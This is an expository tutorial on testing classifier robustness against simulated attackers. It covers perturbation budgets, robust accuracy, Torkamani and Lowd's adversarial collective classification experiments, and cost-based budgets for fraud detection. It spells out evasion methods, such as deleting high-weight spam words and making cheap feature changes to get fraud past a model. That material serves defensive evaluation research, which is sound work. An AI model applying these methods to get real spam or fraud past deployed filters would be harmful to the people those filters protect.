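# Evaluating classifier robustness with simulated attackers: tuning at one budget and testing across a range

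## Background: classifiers, simulated attackers and budgets

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, and malware or harmless software for a program. Usually a learning algorithm fits the function to labelled examples. Some classifiers face adversaries, people who profit from the classifier's errors and adapt to it. To test how well such a classifier will perform against them, evaluators use a simulated attacker, a procedure that stands in for the real adversary and alters inputs to make the classifier err. An attacker that can replace the whole input can always succeed, so evaluators set a budget, which limits how many words or pixels the attacker may change, or how far the altered input may be from the original. Evaluators rarely know the real adversary's budget, so a careful evaluator chooses the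 classifier's settings for one assumed budget and then measures accuracy at many others, from zero upward.

A spam filter is a good running example because readers can work out the attacks on it by hand. Its input has one entry for each word in a vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, studied linear filters of this kind. Such a filter adds the weights $w_i$ of the words present to a constant $w_0$, and passes the email as legitimate if the score $g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + w_0$ is below zero.

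The designer splits the labelled emails into three parts. The learning algorithm uses the training data to set the weights. The designer uses the validation data to compare settings that the algorithm does not choose, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. The designer sets the test data aside until the end, and accuracy on them is the figure people quote.

That figure is a forecast that depends on what Biggio and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, which is that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the data the designer collected. Cross-validation and bootstrapping also depend on this assumption, because they only resample the old data. Spammers deliberately violate it by inserting "good words" that are common in legitimate mail and misspelling the "bad words" that give spam away. Incoming emails then no longer follow the distribution of the training data,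 but the designer's test emails still do. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, repeat a joke that Reuters-21578, a collection of news articles used to test text classifiers, "never tried to evade your classifier". A spam filter might score 99% on the designer's test emails while relying almost entirely on two or three heavily weighted words, and the score would not show how few edits it takes to get past the filter.

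The spammer in this example attacks at test time, when the classifier's weights are already fixed, and changes only its input. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik (2023) distinguishes these attacks from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the algorithm learns the wrong weights.

Designers simulate attacks because nobody has attacked a new spam filter before it is deployed, and archived spam was written to beat other filters. In some fields, attacks of any sort are scarce. Cárdenas and Baras point out that normal events vastly outnumber attacks in intrusion detection. They also doubt that a designer can learn the attacker's behaviour from past data at all, since the attacker is free to change strategy afterwards. Biggio and colleagues describe a "reactive" arms race in which the designer studies each new attack after it appears,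 retrains the classifier, perhaps adds features, and waits for the next attack. They recommend simulating likely attacks before deployment instead. They claim only that this delays the arms race, because each step then takes the attacker more time and skill. How much a simulation is worth depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Robust accuracy

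Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. Let $S_b(x)$ be the set of all inputs into which an attacker with budget $b$ can turn $x$, including $x$ itself. For the spam filter, $S_b(x)$ contains every word list that differs from $x$ in at most $b$ places. Robust accuracy at budget $b$, over $n$ test inputs, is

$$A(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every}\ x' \in S_b(x_i)\big].$$

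The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An input counts as an error if even one permitted change makes the label wrong, because the attacker is assumed to find that change.

The label $y_i$ stays fixed when the input changes, so the formula assumes that no change within the budget alters the input's correct label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that this assumption motivates the usual restriction to small changes. The assumption is less reliable for text. Vorobeychik observes that even a few arbitrary changes to a word list will typically fail to preserve the meaning. A spam message without its sales words, for example, may no longer work as an advertisement.

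Consider an invented filter with a vocabulary of five words. Its weights are +3 for "prize", +2 for "free", +1 for "click", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda", and the constant is −0.5. The test set holds ten emails. Five are legitimate, and the filter classifies all of them correctly. The other five are spam:

| Words in the spam email | Score | Fewest changes that get it through |
|---|---|---|
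| click, meeting | −1.5 | 0 (it passes already) |
| prize, meeting | 0.5 | 1 |
| free, click | 2.5 | 2 |
| prize, free | 4.5 | 2 |
| prize, free, click | 5.5 | 3 |

The last column comes from the attack that Biggio and colleagues derive for linear filters. Each change shifts the score by the weight of one word, regardless of the other words, so the attacker's best strategy is to go through the vocabulary from the largest weight (ignoring sign) to the smallest, deleting present words with positive weights and inserting absent words with negative weights until the budget runs out. For the last email in the table, the attacker deletes "prize", which brings the score to 2.5, then deletes "free" (0.5) and inserts "meeting" (−1.5), which gets the email past the filter.

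Senders of legitimate emails don't want them marked as spam, so nobody alters these emails, and $S_b(x)$ contains only $x$ at every budget. The filter's robust accuracy is $A(0) = 0.9$, $A(1) = 0.8$, $A(2) = 0.6$ and $A(3) = 0.5$, and it stays at 0.5 for larger budgets. Against an attacker with three changes, the filter catches no spam, and the 50% of emails it classifies correctly are all legitimate.

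At budget zero the attacker can't change anything, so $S_0(x)$ contains only $x$ and the condition in the formula becomes $f(x) = y$. $A(0)$ is therefore ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy.

$A$ cannot rise as the budget grows, provided that the sets are nested, so that $S_b(x) \subseteq S_{b'}(x)$ whenever $b \le b'$. This means the attacker can do anything with a larger budget that was possible with a smaller one. A classifier that is right on every member of the larger set is then right on every member of the smaller set, so a test input can switch from correct to an error as $b$ increases, but it cannot switch back. Carlini and colleagues use this to check the evaluator's own work. If an attack ever succeeds less often at a larger budget, the attack is probably faulty.

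The nesting condition is needed because without it, a larger budget could mean a weaker attacker. Suppose the spammer had to change *exactly* $b$ words. With one change, he gets the email "prize, meeting" past the filter. With five, he has to flip every word in the vocabulary, which leaves "free, click, agenda" with a score of 1.5, and the filter catches it. Allowing *at most* $b$ changes avoids this, because a spammer with a budget of five can still change just one word.

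Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, equivalently define robust accuracy at budget $b$ as the share of inputs for which the smallest change that makes the classifier err has size greater than $b$. This size is zero if the classifier already errs on the input. The last column of the table lists these sizes for the spam, and one size per input is enough to draw the whole robustness curve, the plot of $A(b)$ against $b$.

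### Perturbation budget and search effort

The linear filter is an easy case because sorting the weights gives the best attack. In most modern classifiers, the effect of one word depends on the others, so the attacker has to search. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and at most three changes, each email has about 167 billion altered versions. Carlini and colleagues note that one could often compute the worst case in principle by trying everything, but this is usually intractable, so evaluators approximate it with attacks. An attack that finds a misclassified version proves that the input is not robust at that budget, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value on the same test inputs, and a weak search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

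The perturbation budget, $b$ in $A(b)$, limits how much the attacker may change the data. Changing the budget changes the true value of $A(b)$. Search effort is the computation used to look for a successful change within that limit, such as steps, restarts and queries to the model. More search effort doesn't change the true value, but it brings the estimate closer to it.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the perturbation budget on one graph and against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries, on another. On the second graph, a defence that collapses only after 100 iterations ranks as more resistant than one that collapses after 10, although the worst-case accuracy of both is zero. It is debatable how reassuring that higher ranking is. Carlini and colleagues can think of few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps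 of gradient descent (repeated small changes in the direction that most helps the attack) but not 1,000. Queries are different when the model runs on someone else's server and the owner can cap them. The cap is then a limit on the attacker and belongs in the threat model, still as a separate number from $b$.

Papers use "budget" both for how much an attacker may change the input and for how much effort the attacker may spend searching. Scionis and colleagues call the first a "perturbation budget" and the second a "query budget", which counts forward and backward passes through the model. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended image classifiers, refers to "perturbation and computation budgets" and later to an "iteration budget". A sentence such as "the defence held up at five times the budget" can therefore mean that the attacker was allowed much larger changes, or only that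 the attacker searched for longer. The units show which is meant, since words, pixels and distances measure perturbation, while steps, restarts and queries measure effort.

### Training, tuning and test budgets

Apart from search effort, a single evaluation can involve several perturbation budgets. One is used in adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered, either in place of the original inputs or alongside them. The standard algorithm alternates between finding harmful changes to the training inputs under the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the altered inputs.

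Vorobeychik gives the problem that this procedure tries to solve. In the notation used above, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{x' \in S_b(x_i)} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x'), y_i\big).$$

The $b$ in this expression is the training budget, for which *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) records "defense budget" as another name. The inner maximum is the attacker's search again, usually a fixed number of gradient steps for a neural network. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to this search. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the gain in robustness comes with severely degraded performance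 on unaltered inputs. A designer therefore has reason not to set the training budget as high as possible, and needs some way of choosing it.

Suppose the designer of a spam filter trains four versions, with training budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 4 words. She guesses that spammers will change about three words per email, so she lets a simulated attacker change up to three words in each validation spam, attacking each version separately. If the four versions then classify 58%, 71%, 80% and 76% of the validation emails correctly, she keeps the one with a training budget of 2. Her tuning budget is three words, the budget of the attacker on the validation data she uses to choose between settings.

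The winning classifier was not trained at three words, the attack strength it was chosen to withstand. The training budget is a setting like any other, and the value that works best on the validation data has to be found by trial. That value can differ from the budget used for selection because training uses different emails and a loss that only approximates the error rate.

Then she attacks the chosen filter on the test data with test budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 words. At the last point on the curve, the training budget is 2, the tuning budget 3 and the test budget 6. If she reported only that "we evaluated the filter at budget 6", readers would not know which budgets she had used to train and tune it. She uses the same filter at every test budget. If she picked a new version for each one, the curve would combine results from several filters, and in practice she could not choose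 the right one without knowing the spammer's strength. Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, kept the training, tuning and test budgets separate in this way in experiments with Daniel Lowd, and tested over a range because a designer rarely knows the adversary's exact strength in advance.

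## A complete example: the 2013 experiments of Torkamani and Lowd

The spam filter in the previous section labels each email separately. Torkamani and Lowd worked on collective classification, in which the classifier labels linked items jointly, using both the links and each item's features. Detecting web spam is an example, because linked pages tend to be of the same kind. Torkamani described the experiments in a project report at the University of Oregon in March 2013, and Torkamani and Lowd published the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning that June. The study is a good model for a budget sweep because its attacker is simple enough to describe in full.

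### Labelling linked items

The classifier scores every possible labelling of the whole set and chooses the one with the highest score. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if item $i$ has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the label of item $i$. The score is

$$h(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} w_j^{y_i}\, x_{ij} \;+ \sum_{\substack{\text{links } (i,i')\\ y_i = y_{i'}}} w_e^{y_i}.$$

In the first sum, $w_j^k$ is the weight of feature $j$ as evidence for class $k$. The second sum adds a link weight $w_e^k$ whenever both ends of a link have the label $k$. Link weights cannot be negative, so a link can only favour agreement. Such a model is an associative Markov network (AMN). With two classes, a fast algorithm finds the best labelling exactly, even though 100 items have $2^{100}$ possible labellings.

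Suppose a political blog contains one typically liberal word and one typically conservative word of equal weight. A classifier can't label the blog from its words alone, but if seven of its eight neighbours are liberal, it can use the links to label the blog liberal. However, if an attacker gets most of the neighbours mislabelled, the links will cause the classifier to mislabel the blog too, even if nobody has changed the blog's own words.

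### Building the worst case into training

Torkamani's attacker may flip up to $D$ binary features, which means inserting absent words or deleting present ones. $D$ is a total for the whole set of items, so the attacker can spend ten flips on one blog and none on the next. The learner should find weights with which the true labelling $y$ beats every wrong labelling $y'$, whatever the attacker does. It should win by a margin of at least $\Delta(y',y)$, the number of items that $y'$ labels wrongly. The learner therefore minimises

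$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi \;\ge\; \max_{x',\,y'}\big[h(x',y') - h(x',y) + \Delta(y',y)\big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over all versions of the data with at most $D$ flips. The maximum on the right is the margin loss, the largest amount by which any wrong labelling defeats the requirement. The setting $C$ fixes how heavily this loss counts against the penalty for large weights.

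For fixed weights, Torkamani turns the attacker's problem into a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The score multiplies features by labels, and both vary in the attacker's problem, so he replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that force it to the right value. He also lets features and labels take fractional values, which could mean flipping half a word, but he proves that with two classes at least one optimal attack flips only whole features.

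The learner's problem still has a maximum inside a minimum, and Torkamani removes the maximum with duality. Every linear program that maximises a quantity has a dual, a second linear program that minimises a different quantity and has the same optimal value. In a smaller example, suppose an attacker may delete two of three words, which contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the score. The most he can remove is 5. In the dual, we choose a number $z \geq 0$ to minimise $2z$ plus the amount by which each word's contribution exceeds $z$, if it does. This total is 6 when $z$ is 0 or 3, and 5 when $z$ is 1 or 2. No $z$ gives a total below 5, so the dual's minimum equals the attacker's maximum.

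The learner can therefore choose the dual variables together with the weights, without searching through attacks during training. Any feasible values of the dual variables give an upper bound on the loss from the worst attack, and minimising makes that bound as tight as possible. The full problem becomes one convex quadratic program, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Torkamani solved most of these programs in under a minute on a single processor core.

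### Four classifiers and three data sets

Torkamani calls the resulting classifier CACC, for Convex Adversarial Collective Classification. He compared it with three others, each of which is CACC with something switched off:

| Classifier | Uses links | Trained against an attacker | Relation to CACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | no | no | $D = 0$ and link weights 0 |
| SVMInvar | no | yes | link weights 0 |
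| AMN | yes | no | $D = 0$ |
| CACC | yes | yes | the full method |

Because of this nesting, a difference in results between AMN and CACC can be traced to the training budget, and one between SVMInvar and CACC to the use of links.

The first data set consists of ten synthetic random graphs. Each graph has 100 items, half positive and half negative, and 30 features (words). Ten features favour the positive class, ten favour the negative class, and ten are neutral. Half of the items have on average two words for their own class, one for the other class and three neutral ones. The rest have on average one word for each class and three neutral words, so only their links indicate their class. Each item has on average eight neighbours, seven of them in its own class.

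The second data set started as 1,490 political blogs from the 2004 American election, with their links and their labels as liberal or conservative. Torkamani and Lowd collected the blogs' words again in early and late February and early and late May 2012, removed the blogs that had died or turned into spam, and kept the 100 words that best predicted the label. They chose these words without looking at the late May data, which they reserved for the test.

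For the third, they took news articles on four subjects (crude oil, grain, trade and foreign exchange) from the Reuters-21578 collection. They used 200 words as features and linked each article to the two most similar ones. Each of the seven time periods had 300 to 400 articles, according to Lowd's slides on this work, *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*. The proof that optimal attacks flip whole features covers only two classes, so it does not apply here, but Torkamani reports that all the solutions on Reuters were whole anyway.

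None of the three data sets contains a real adversary. The experiments show how the classifiers perform against the simulated one and, on the blog and news data, how they perform as topics change over time.

### Tuning at three budgets, testing up to 25%

To tune and test the classifiers, Torkamani gave the attacker full knowledge of the weights and let it solve the linear program against each classifier separately. He ran the experiment three times, with tuning budgets of 0%, 10% and 20%. Each time he chose the settings that gave the fewest errors on the attacked validation data, then attacked the test data with budgets from 0% to 25%. A classifier tuned at 10% faced attackers both weaker and stronger than the one it was tuned for.

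All four classifiers have the setting $C$. Torkamani tried nine values, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{4}$ in powers of ten, and then searched more finely around the best. CACC and SVMInvar also have the training budget $D$, so for them he repeated this search at every candidate value of $D$ and kept the best pair. A joint search matters because both settings limit the weights, and the best $C$ for one training budget need not be the best for another. The SVM and the AMN had no defence to adjust, but he tuned their $C$ on attacked data too, which made the comparison fairer.

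Torkamani split the dated data by time. For the blogs, he chose the settings on the February data, learned the weights on early May and tested on late May. For Reuters, he tuned on periods $t$ and $t+1$, learned the weights on period $t+1$ and tested on period $t+2$. In both cases, the settings had to work across one gap in time before the test introduced another. A random split would have mixed old and new articles and hidden the drift. The synthetic graphs have no dates, so he used ten-fold cross-validation for them.

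It is less clear how many flips the percentages stand for. In the project report, Torkamani defines them as shares of "the total number of features present in the data". His dissertation, *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Torkamani, 2016), repeats the phrase, and Lowd's slides have "10% of the attributes". The total could include every entry in the data, whether 0 or 1. A synthetic graph has $100 \times 30 = 3{,}000$ entries, so 10% would be 300 flips, or three per item. Alternatively, the total could include only the words that occur. Fifty items with about six words each and fifty with about five make about 550, so 10% would be about 55 flips, or roughly one for every two items. The two interpretations differ by a factor of more than five, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to settle which is meant.

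Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already used both worst-case training and attacked validation data in *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their classifier, FDROP, is a support vector machine trained against an attacker who deletes the $K$ most useful features of each example. Like Torkamani and Lowd, they used duality to reduce training to a quadratic program. They trained FDROP on intact images of handwritten digits, 50 per digit, and tested it on images from which they had deleted 0 to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. In two spam experiments they deleted up to 50 features. They chose $K$ using 200 held-out examples with the same deletions as the test data, separately for every pair of digits and every number of deletions. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best $K$ was 25, which makes sense because 25 well-chosen deletions can do as much harm as a larger number of random ones. FDROP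 lost less accuracy than an ordinary support vector machine as the deletions increased. But each point on its accuracy curve comes from a classifier tuned for that number of deletions, whereas Torkamani and Lowd kept the settings fixed while they varied the test budget.

### Results

Under attack, CACC had the lowest error at almost every test budget, on all three data sets and at all three tuning budgets. Without an attack, it did about as well as the AMN and slightly better on the blogs.

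Tuning against a stronger attacker made CACC more robust to strong attacks, as expected, but it had surprisingly little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. At a test budget of zero, CACC tuned at 20% had an error rate less than one percentage point higher than CACC tuned at 0% on the synthetic graphs and on Reuters, and slightly lower on the blogs. Torkamani calls this the effect of "training against" a 20% adversary, but the 20% is the tuning budget. He doesn't report the training budget, which was whatever value of $D$ the grid search selected. Perhaps a classifier can be robust on these data without losing much accuracy, or perhaps the search selected a fairly small $D$.

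Torkamani suggests that drift explains the blog results, since a classifier that doesn't rely on a few words loses less accuracy when those words become less common. There is similar evidence for FDROP. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors trained FDROP on one person's email and tested it on three other inboxes, without deleting any features. With $K = 14$, it classified 86.6% of the messages correctly, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary support vector machine.

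The AMN, which uses links but has no defence, failed differently from the other classifiers. At small test budgets it beat SVMInvar because it could use information from the links. At larger budgets it did very poorly, and its error on the blogs jumped abruptly. Torkamani traces the jump to one or two of the eight cross-validation folds, where the attacker had altered so many blogs that the links made the classifier mislabel others. In those folds the AMN did worse than the plain SVM, which ignores links. Averaging across folds understates such a failure. If the error in one fold out of eight rises by 60 percentage points and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 7.5. Someone who runs a single network would therefore want to see the results for each fold.

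Torkamani also tried an attacker that flips features at random. Even at the largest budgets, it had little effect on any of the four classifiers. Random flips often change words with little weight, and the flips that help the attacker tend to be offset by those that hurt it. An evaluator who simulated only random flips would have concluded that all four classifiers were robust, including the AMN.

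The learned weights help explain the difference between the AMN and CACC. The AMN gave very large weights to a few words, while CACC's weights fell within a narrow range. The damage from flipping words is at most the number of flips times the largest weight. Suppose one spam filter gives three words weights of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives each word a weight of 2. A message with all three words scores 6 on both, but deleting one word can take 3 points off the first score and only 2 off the second. In his dissertation, Torkamani concludes that a designer might get the same robustness by penalising the largest weight directly. Lowd says he and Torkamani later proved an equivalence of this sort for a slightly different attacker.

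### How far the results can be trusted

The attacker maximises margin loss because finding the flips that cause the most errors is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. However, the flips that maximise margin loss do not always cause the most errors. Suppose the attacker can make two flips, each of which shifts the score of one of two unlinked items by one point towards the wrong class. Item A is already misclassified, and item B is correct by 1.5 points, so two flips would make B misclassified. Using both flips on A adds 2 to the margin loss but causes no new error. Using both on B adds only 1.5, because B starts half a point above the required margin of one. The attacker therefore chooses A. As a result, the measured error rates may be too low, and by different amounts for different classifiers.

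The evaluation also somewhat favours CACC, because the linear program inside its training problem also generates the attacks on the validation and test data. CACC is therefore trained to minimise exactly what the attacker maximises. This is a reasonable way to test whether the method does what its designers intended, but the sweep varies only the attacker's strength. The attacker's aim, knowledge and type of change stay the same, except in the runs with random flips.

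The simulated attacker cannot add or remove links, although Torkamani opens the project report with web spammers who post comments on other people's sites to create links to their own. Torkamani left such attacks out because they break the structure that keeps the training problem convex. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) later took them up in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*. The attacker is also too powerful in one respect, since he can alter items of both classes, whereas a web spammer normally controls only the spam. Torkamani notes that a designer can add constraints that protect some items or give each page its own budget, but the experiments do not include them.

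The experiments can't support one claim in the project report, that CACC remains robust "against adversaries of any strength", because the sweep stops at 25%. The corresponding chapter of the dissertation omits the sentence. On the synthetic graphs, the claim can't be literally true of any accurate classifier. An item with informative words has about two words for its own class and one for the other, so an attacker can reverse the balance by deleting one of the two and inserting a word of the other class. Doing this to all 50 informative items takes about 100 flips, and the other 50 need none because their words already favour neither class. The result looks like an ordinary graph with the two classes exchanged, so a classifier that labels 90% of items correctly on ordinary graphs will mislabel about 90% of them on this one.

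This count also helps show what the percentages refer to. If they refer to all 3,000 entries, a tuning budget of 20% is 600 flips, six times what the attacker needs to exchange the classes. No setting that was accurate on intact data could then have withstood a competent attack on the validation data, and the grid search would have favoured classifiers that do little better than guess. But tuning at 20% raised the error on intact graphs by less than one percentage point. The percentages more likely refer to the roughly 550 words that occur, in which case exchanging the classes takes a budget of about 18%. Even then, no accurate classifier can withstand the best possible attack at the budgets in the last part of the sweep. A low error rate on the synthetic graphs at 25% would therefore suggest that the simulated attacker had missed that attack.

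## Defining the attacker and the unit of its budget

An evaluator can avoid ambiguities like the one in Torkamani's percentages by describing the attacker in full before simulating anything. Biggio and colleagues propose specifying the attacker's goal first, then its knowledge and capability, and finally its strategy. They assume that the attacker is rational, so its strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem defined by the first three.

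### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

The attacker's goal includes the kind of harm they want to do and how selective they are. An integrity violation gets malicious inputs past the classifier, an availability violation shuts out legitimate users, and a privacy violation reveals confidential information. A spammer who wants as much spam as possible delivered is attempting an indiscriminate integrity violation. A competitor who wants one company's invoices to land in the spam folder is attempting a targeted availability violation, which an evaluation that alters only spam would not test.

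An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and type of classifier, the learned weights, and any feedback, such as the labels the classifier gives to trial inputs. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume they can keep very little of this secret. Assuming full knowledge is cautious because an attacker who knows everything can do at least as much damage as one who knows less.

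The attacker's capability covers whether he can alter training data, test data or both, and whether he can change the proportion of malicious inputs. It also covers which inputs of each class he controls, which features he can change, and by how much. The perturbation budget is the numerical limit on how much he can change them. An evaluation should state the other limits too, because some features only change together and a malicious program has to keep working.

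For their spam filter, Biggio and colleagues assume a spammer who wants to get as many spam emails through as possible. He knows the filter's features and weights, and he can alter every spam email in the test data but no legitimate ones. He would gain nothing from seeing the training data or trying out emails, because he can already work out the best changes from the weights. They measure attack strength by the number of words he may insert or obfuscate in each email. He uses the attack on linear filters described in the background section.

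They took the first 20,000 emails by date from the public TREC 2007 collection, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They compared eight linear filters: a support vector machine and a logistic regression at each of four vocabulary sizes (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words). They plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, and measured the area under this curve up to 10% of legitimate mail blocked, so a perfect filter scores 0.1. They used this measure rather than accuracy because blocking a legitimate email does much more harm than letting spam through.

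Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly. As the spammer changed more words, the filters' scores fell at very different rates, and all reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words per email, when all the spam got through. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best throughout, but a designer would have had no reason to choose it from the results without an attack.

This comparison depends on the budget's unit. If the budget had been 1% of the vocabulary, the spammer could have changed 10 words against the smallest filters and 200 against the largest. The largest filters would have looked weaker only because they faced a stronger attacker.

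### Counts and distances

Counting works well for word lists because a word is either present or absent, so all changes are the same size. A pixel or a salary can change by a little or a lot, and evaluators usually limit a distance instead. Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the change to an input, with entries $\delta_j$. The four usual measures of its size are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \#\{j : \delta_j \neq 0\},\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2},\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

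People call all four norms, although the first is not strictly one, since doubling a change leaves it the same. Here are their values for two changes to an input with three features:

| Norm | What it measures | $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$ | $\delta = (0, 0, 6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | total change | 7 | 6 |
| $\ell_2$ | straight-line distance | 5 | 6 |
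| $\ell_\infty$ | largest single change | 4 | 6 |

Which change is larger depends on the norm. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 can make only the first change, while an attacker with an $\ell_0$ budget of 1 can make only the second.

An $\ell_0$ budget suits an attacker who can change only a few features, but by any amount, such as by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. An $\ell_\infty$ budget suits one who can change every feature slightly, such as by adding faint noise to a whole image. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms limit the overall amount of change, and $\ell_2$ counts one large change more heavily than several small ones with the same total. For a word list, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ both equal the number of changed words. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is useless there because it equals 1 whether the spammer changes one word or all of them.

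According to Vorobeychik, early security research mostly used $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ and computer vision mostly uses $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, largely because of convention rather than any analysis of the threat. Vision researchers originally chose norms because a small enough budget was an easy way to get noise that people can't see. An evaluator may want to keep the customary norm to make the results comparable with published ones, but the custom isn't evidence of what a real attacker can do.

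### Costs in money or labour

Changes of equal size can take very different amounts of effort. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) estimates what a fraudster would pay to change each of three entries in a card transaction's record. It puts changing the device type at $0.10, because software can fake it, and changing the email domain at $0.20. Changing the type of payment card costs about $20, the price on darknet marketplaces at the time. Each change replaces one category with another, so all three have an $\ell_0$ size of 1, but changing the card type costs about 200 times as much as changing the device type.

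A distance budget can also rule out cheap changes. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests for fraud and credit-risk models, uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on rescaled data. For a numerical field, this is a tenth of a standard deviation. Switching a category means changing one entry from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, and each change is ten times the budget, so taken literally, the budget rules out even the ten-cent change of device.

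A budget in dollars lets the evaluator test directly what an attacker could afford. Kireev and colleagues found that a fraudster with $10 per transaction could get past the classifier in 45% of the cases it had originally classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. With $30, the fraudster succeeded in 57%. Since $10 isn't enough to buy a card, the changes that produced the 45% success rate cost well under a dollar.

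The defender has to estimate what each change costs the attacker. For a data set of home-loan applications, Kireev and colleagues assumed that it costs $0.10 to apply at a different hour, $10 to get a new phone number, and $100 to change official documents, for example by temporarily transferring a car to another owner. These are rough guesses, but the defender only needs a lower bound on the true costs. If the classifier withstands an attacker who has $30 and pays $20 for a card, it also withstands one who has $30 and pays $25, because the higher price doesn't let the attacker make any new changes. Overestimating a price is the dangerous mistake, since it leaves out changes that a real attacker can afford.

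Labour and equipment can also limit an attacker. In 2006, spammers began to put their text into images to get past filters that read only text. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that these images took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send, which limited how many messages a spammer could send. Image spam later declined, though the paper describes the cause as debatable. A budget measured in seconds of work or bytes per message would account for these demands, which a count of changed words or pixels would miss.

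How much an attacker will spend also depends on how much he stands to gain. A fraudster might buy a $20 card for a $2,000 transaction, but not for a $15 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker whose budget for input $x$ is $\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$, where $g(x)$ is the gain from a successful attack and $\tau$ is the smallest profit he will accept. On the loan data, training against an attacker with the same budget for every application gave little protection against one who sought profit, and at one setting it increased his profit. Training against the profit-seeking attacker worked reasonably well against both. This suggests training against an attacker whose budget varies with the gain when the real attacker's aim is unknown, although the evidence comes from only two data sets.

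The main weakness of this approach, as Kireev and colleagues acknowledge, is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, prices, budget and gains, and can get any of them wrong. A sweep over budgets tests only the budget estimate. If a price is doubtful, the evaluator should repeat the sweep with a lower price.

Other work measures the attacker's effort without researching prices. *LowProFool*, an attack described in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), uses a norm that gives more weight to features that experts consider important, so the attack mostly changes the others. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of changed features with the largest change to any one of them, measured on a standardised scale. This discourages the attacker from changing many features, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget alone would allow, and from changing one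 feature by a large amount, which an $\ell_0$ budget alone would allow. The combined measure can be computed automatically for a new data set, but it does not account for what a card or a device costs, so it is better for comparing models across many data sets than for deciding whether a particular fraud would be profitable.

### One budget per input or one for the whole data set

The definition of robust accuracy in the background section gives each email its own budget, whereas Torkamani's attacker had one total for the whole data set. This can make a large difference to accuracy. The five spam emails in the background section need 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 changes to get through. With one change allowed per email, accuracy over all ten emails was 0.8. If the spammer can instead divide the same five changes as he likes, he can use one on the second email and two each on the third and fourth. Four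 emails then get through, and accuracy falls to 0.6, although the average is still one change per spam email.

The effect is greater when every input is hard to alter. Suppose 1,000 spam emails each need ten changes to get past the classifier. An attacker allowed one change per email gets none through, but an attacker with a shared budget of 1,000 changes can make ten changes to each of 100 emails and get those through.

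If the classifier labels each input separately, the evaluator can work out both kinds of robustness from the same measurements. Sort the smallest successful changes so that $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs the attacker controls. A shared budget $B$ then causes $k$ errors, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k \le B.$$

The resulting accuracy is never lower than if every input had a budget of $B$, and never higher than if every input had $B/n$. In the example with five spam emails and five changes, it is 0.6, between the bounds of 0.5 and 0.8. The sum doesn't work for linked items like Torkamani's blogs, where one change can cause errors on several items.

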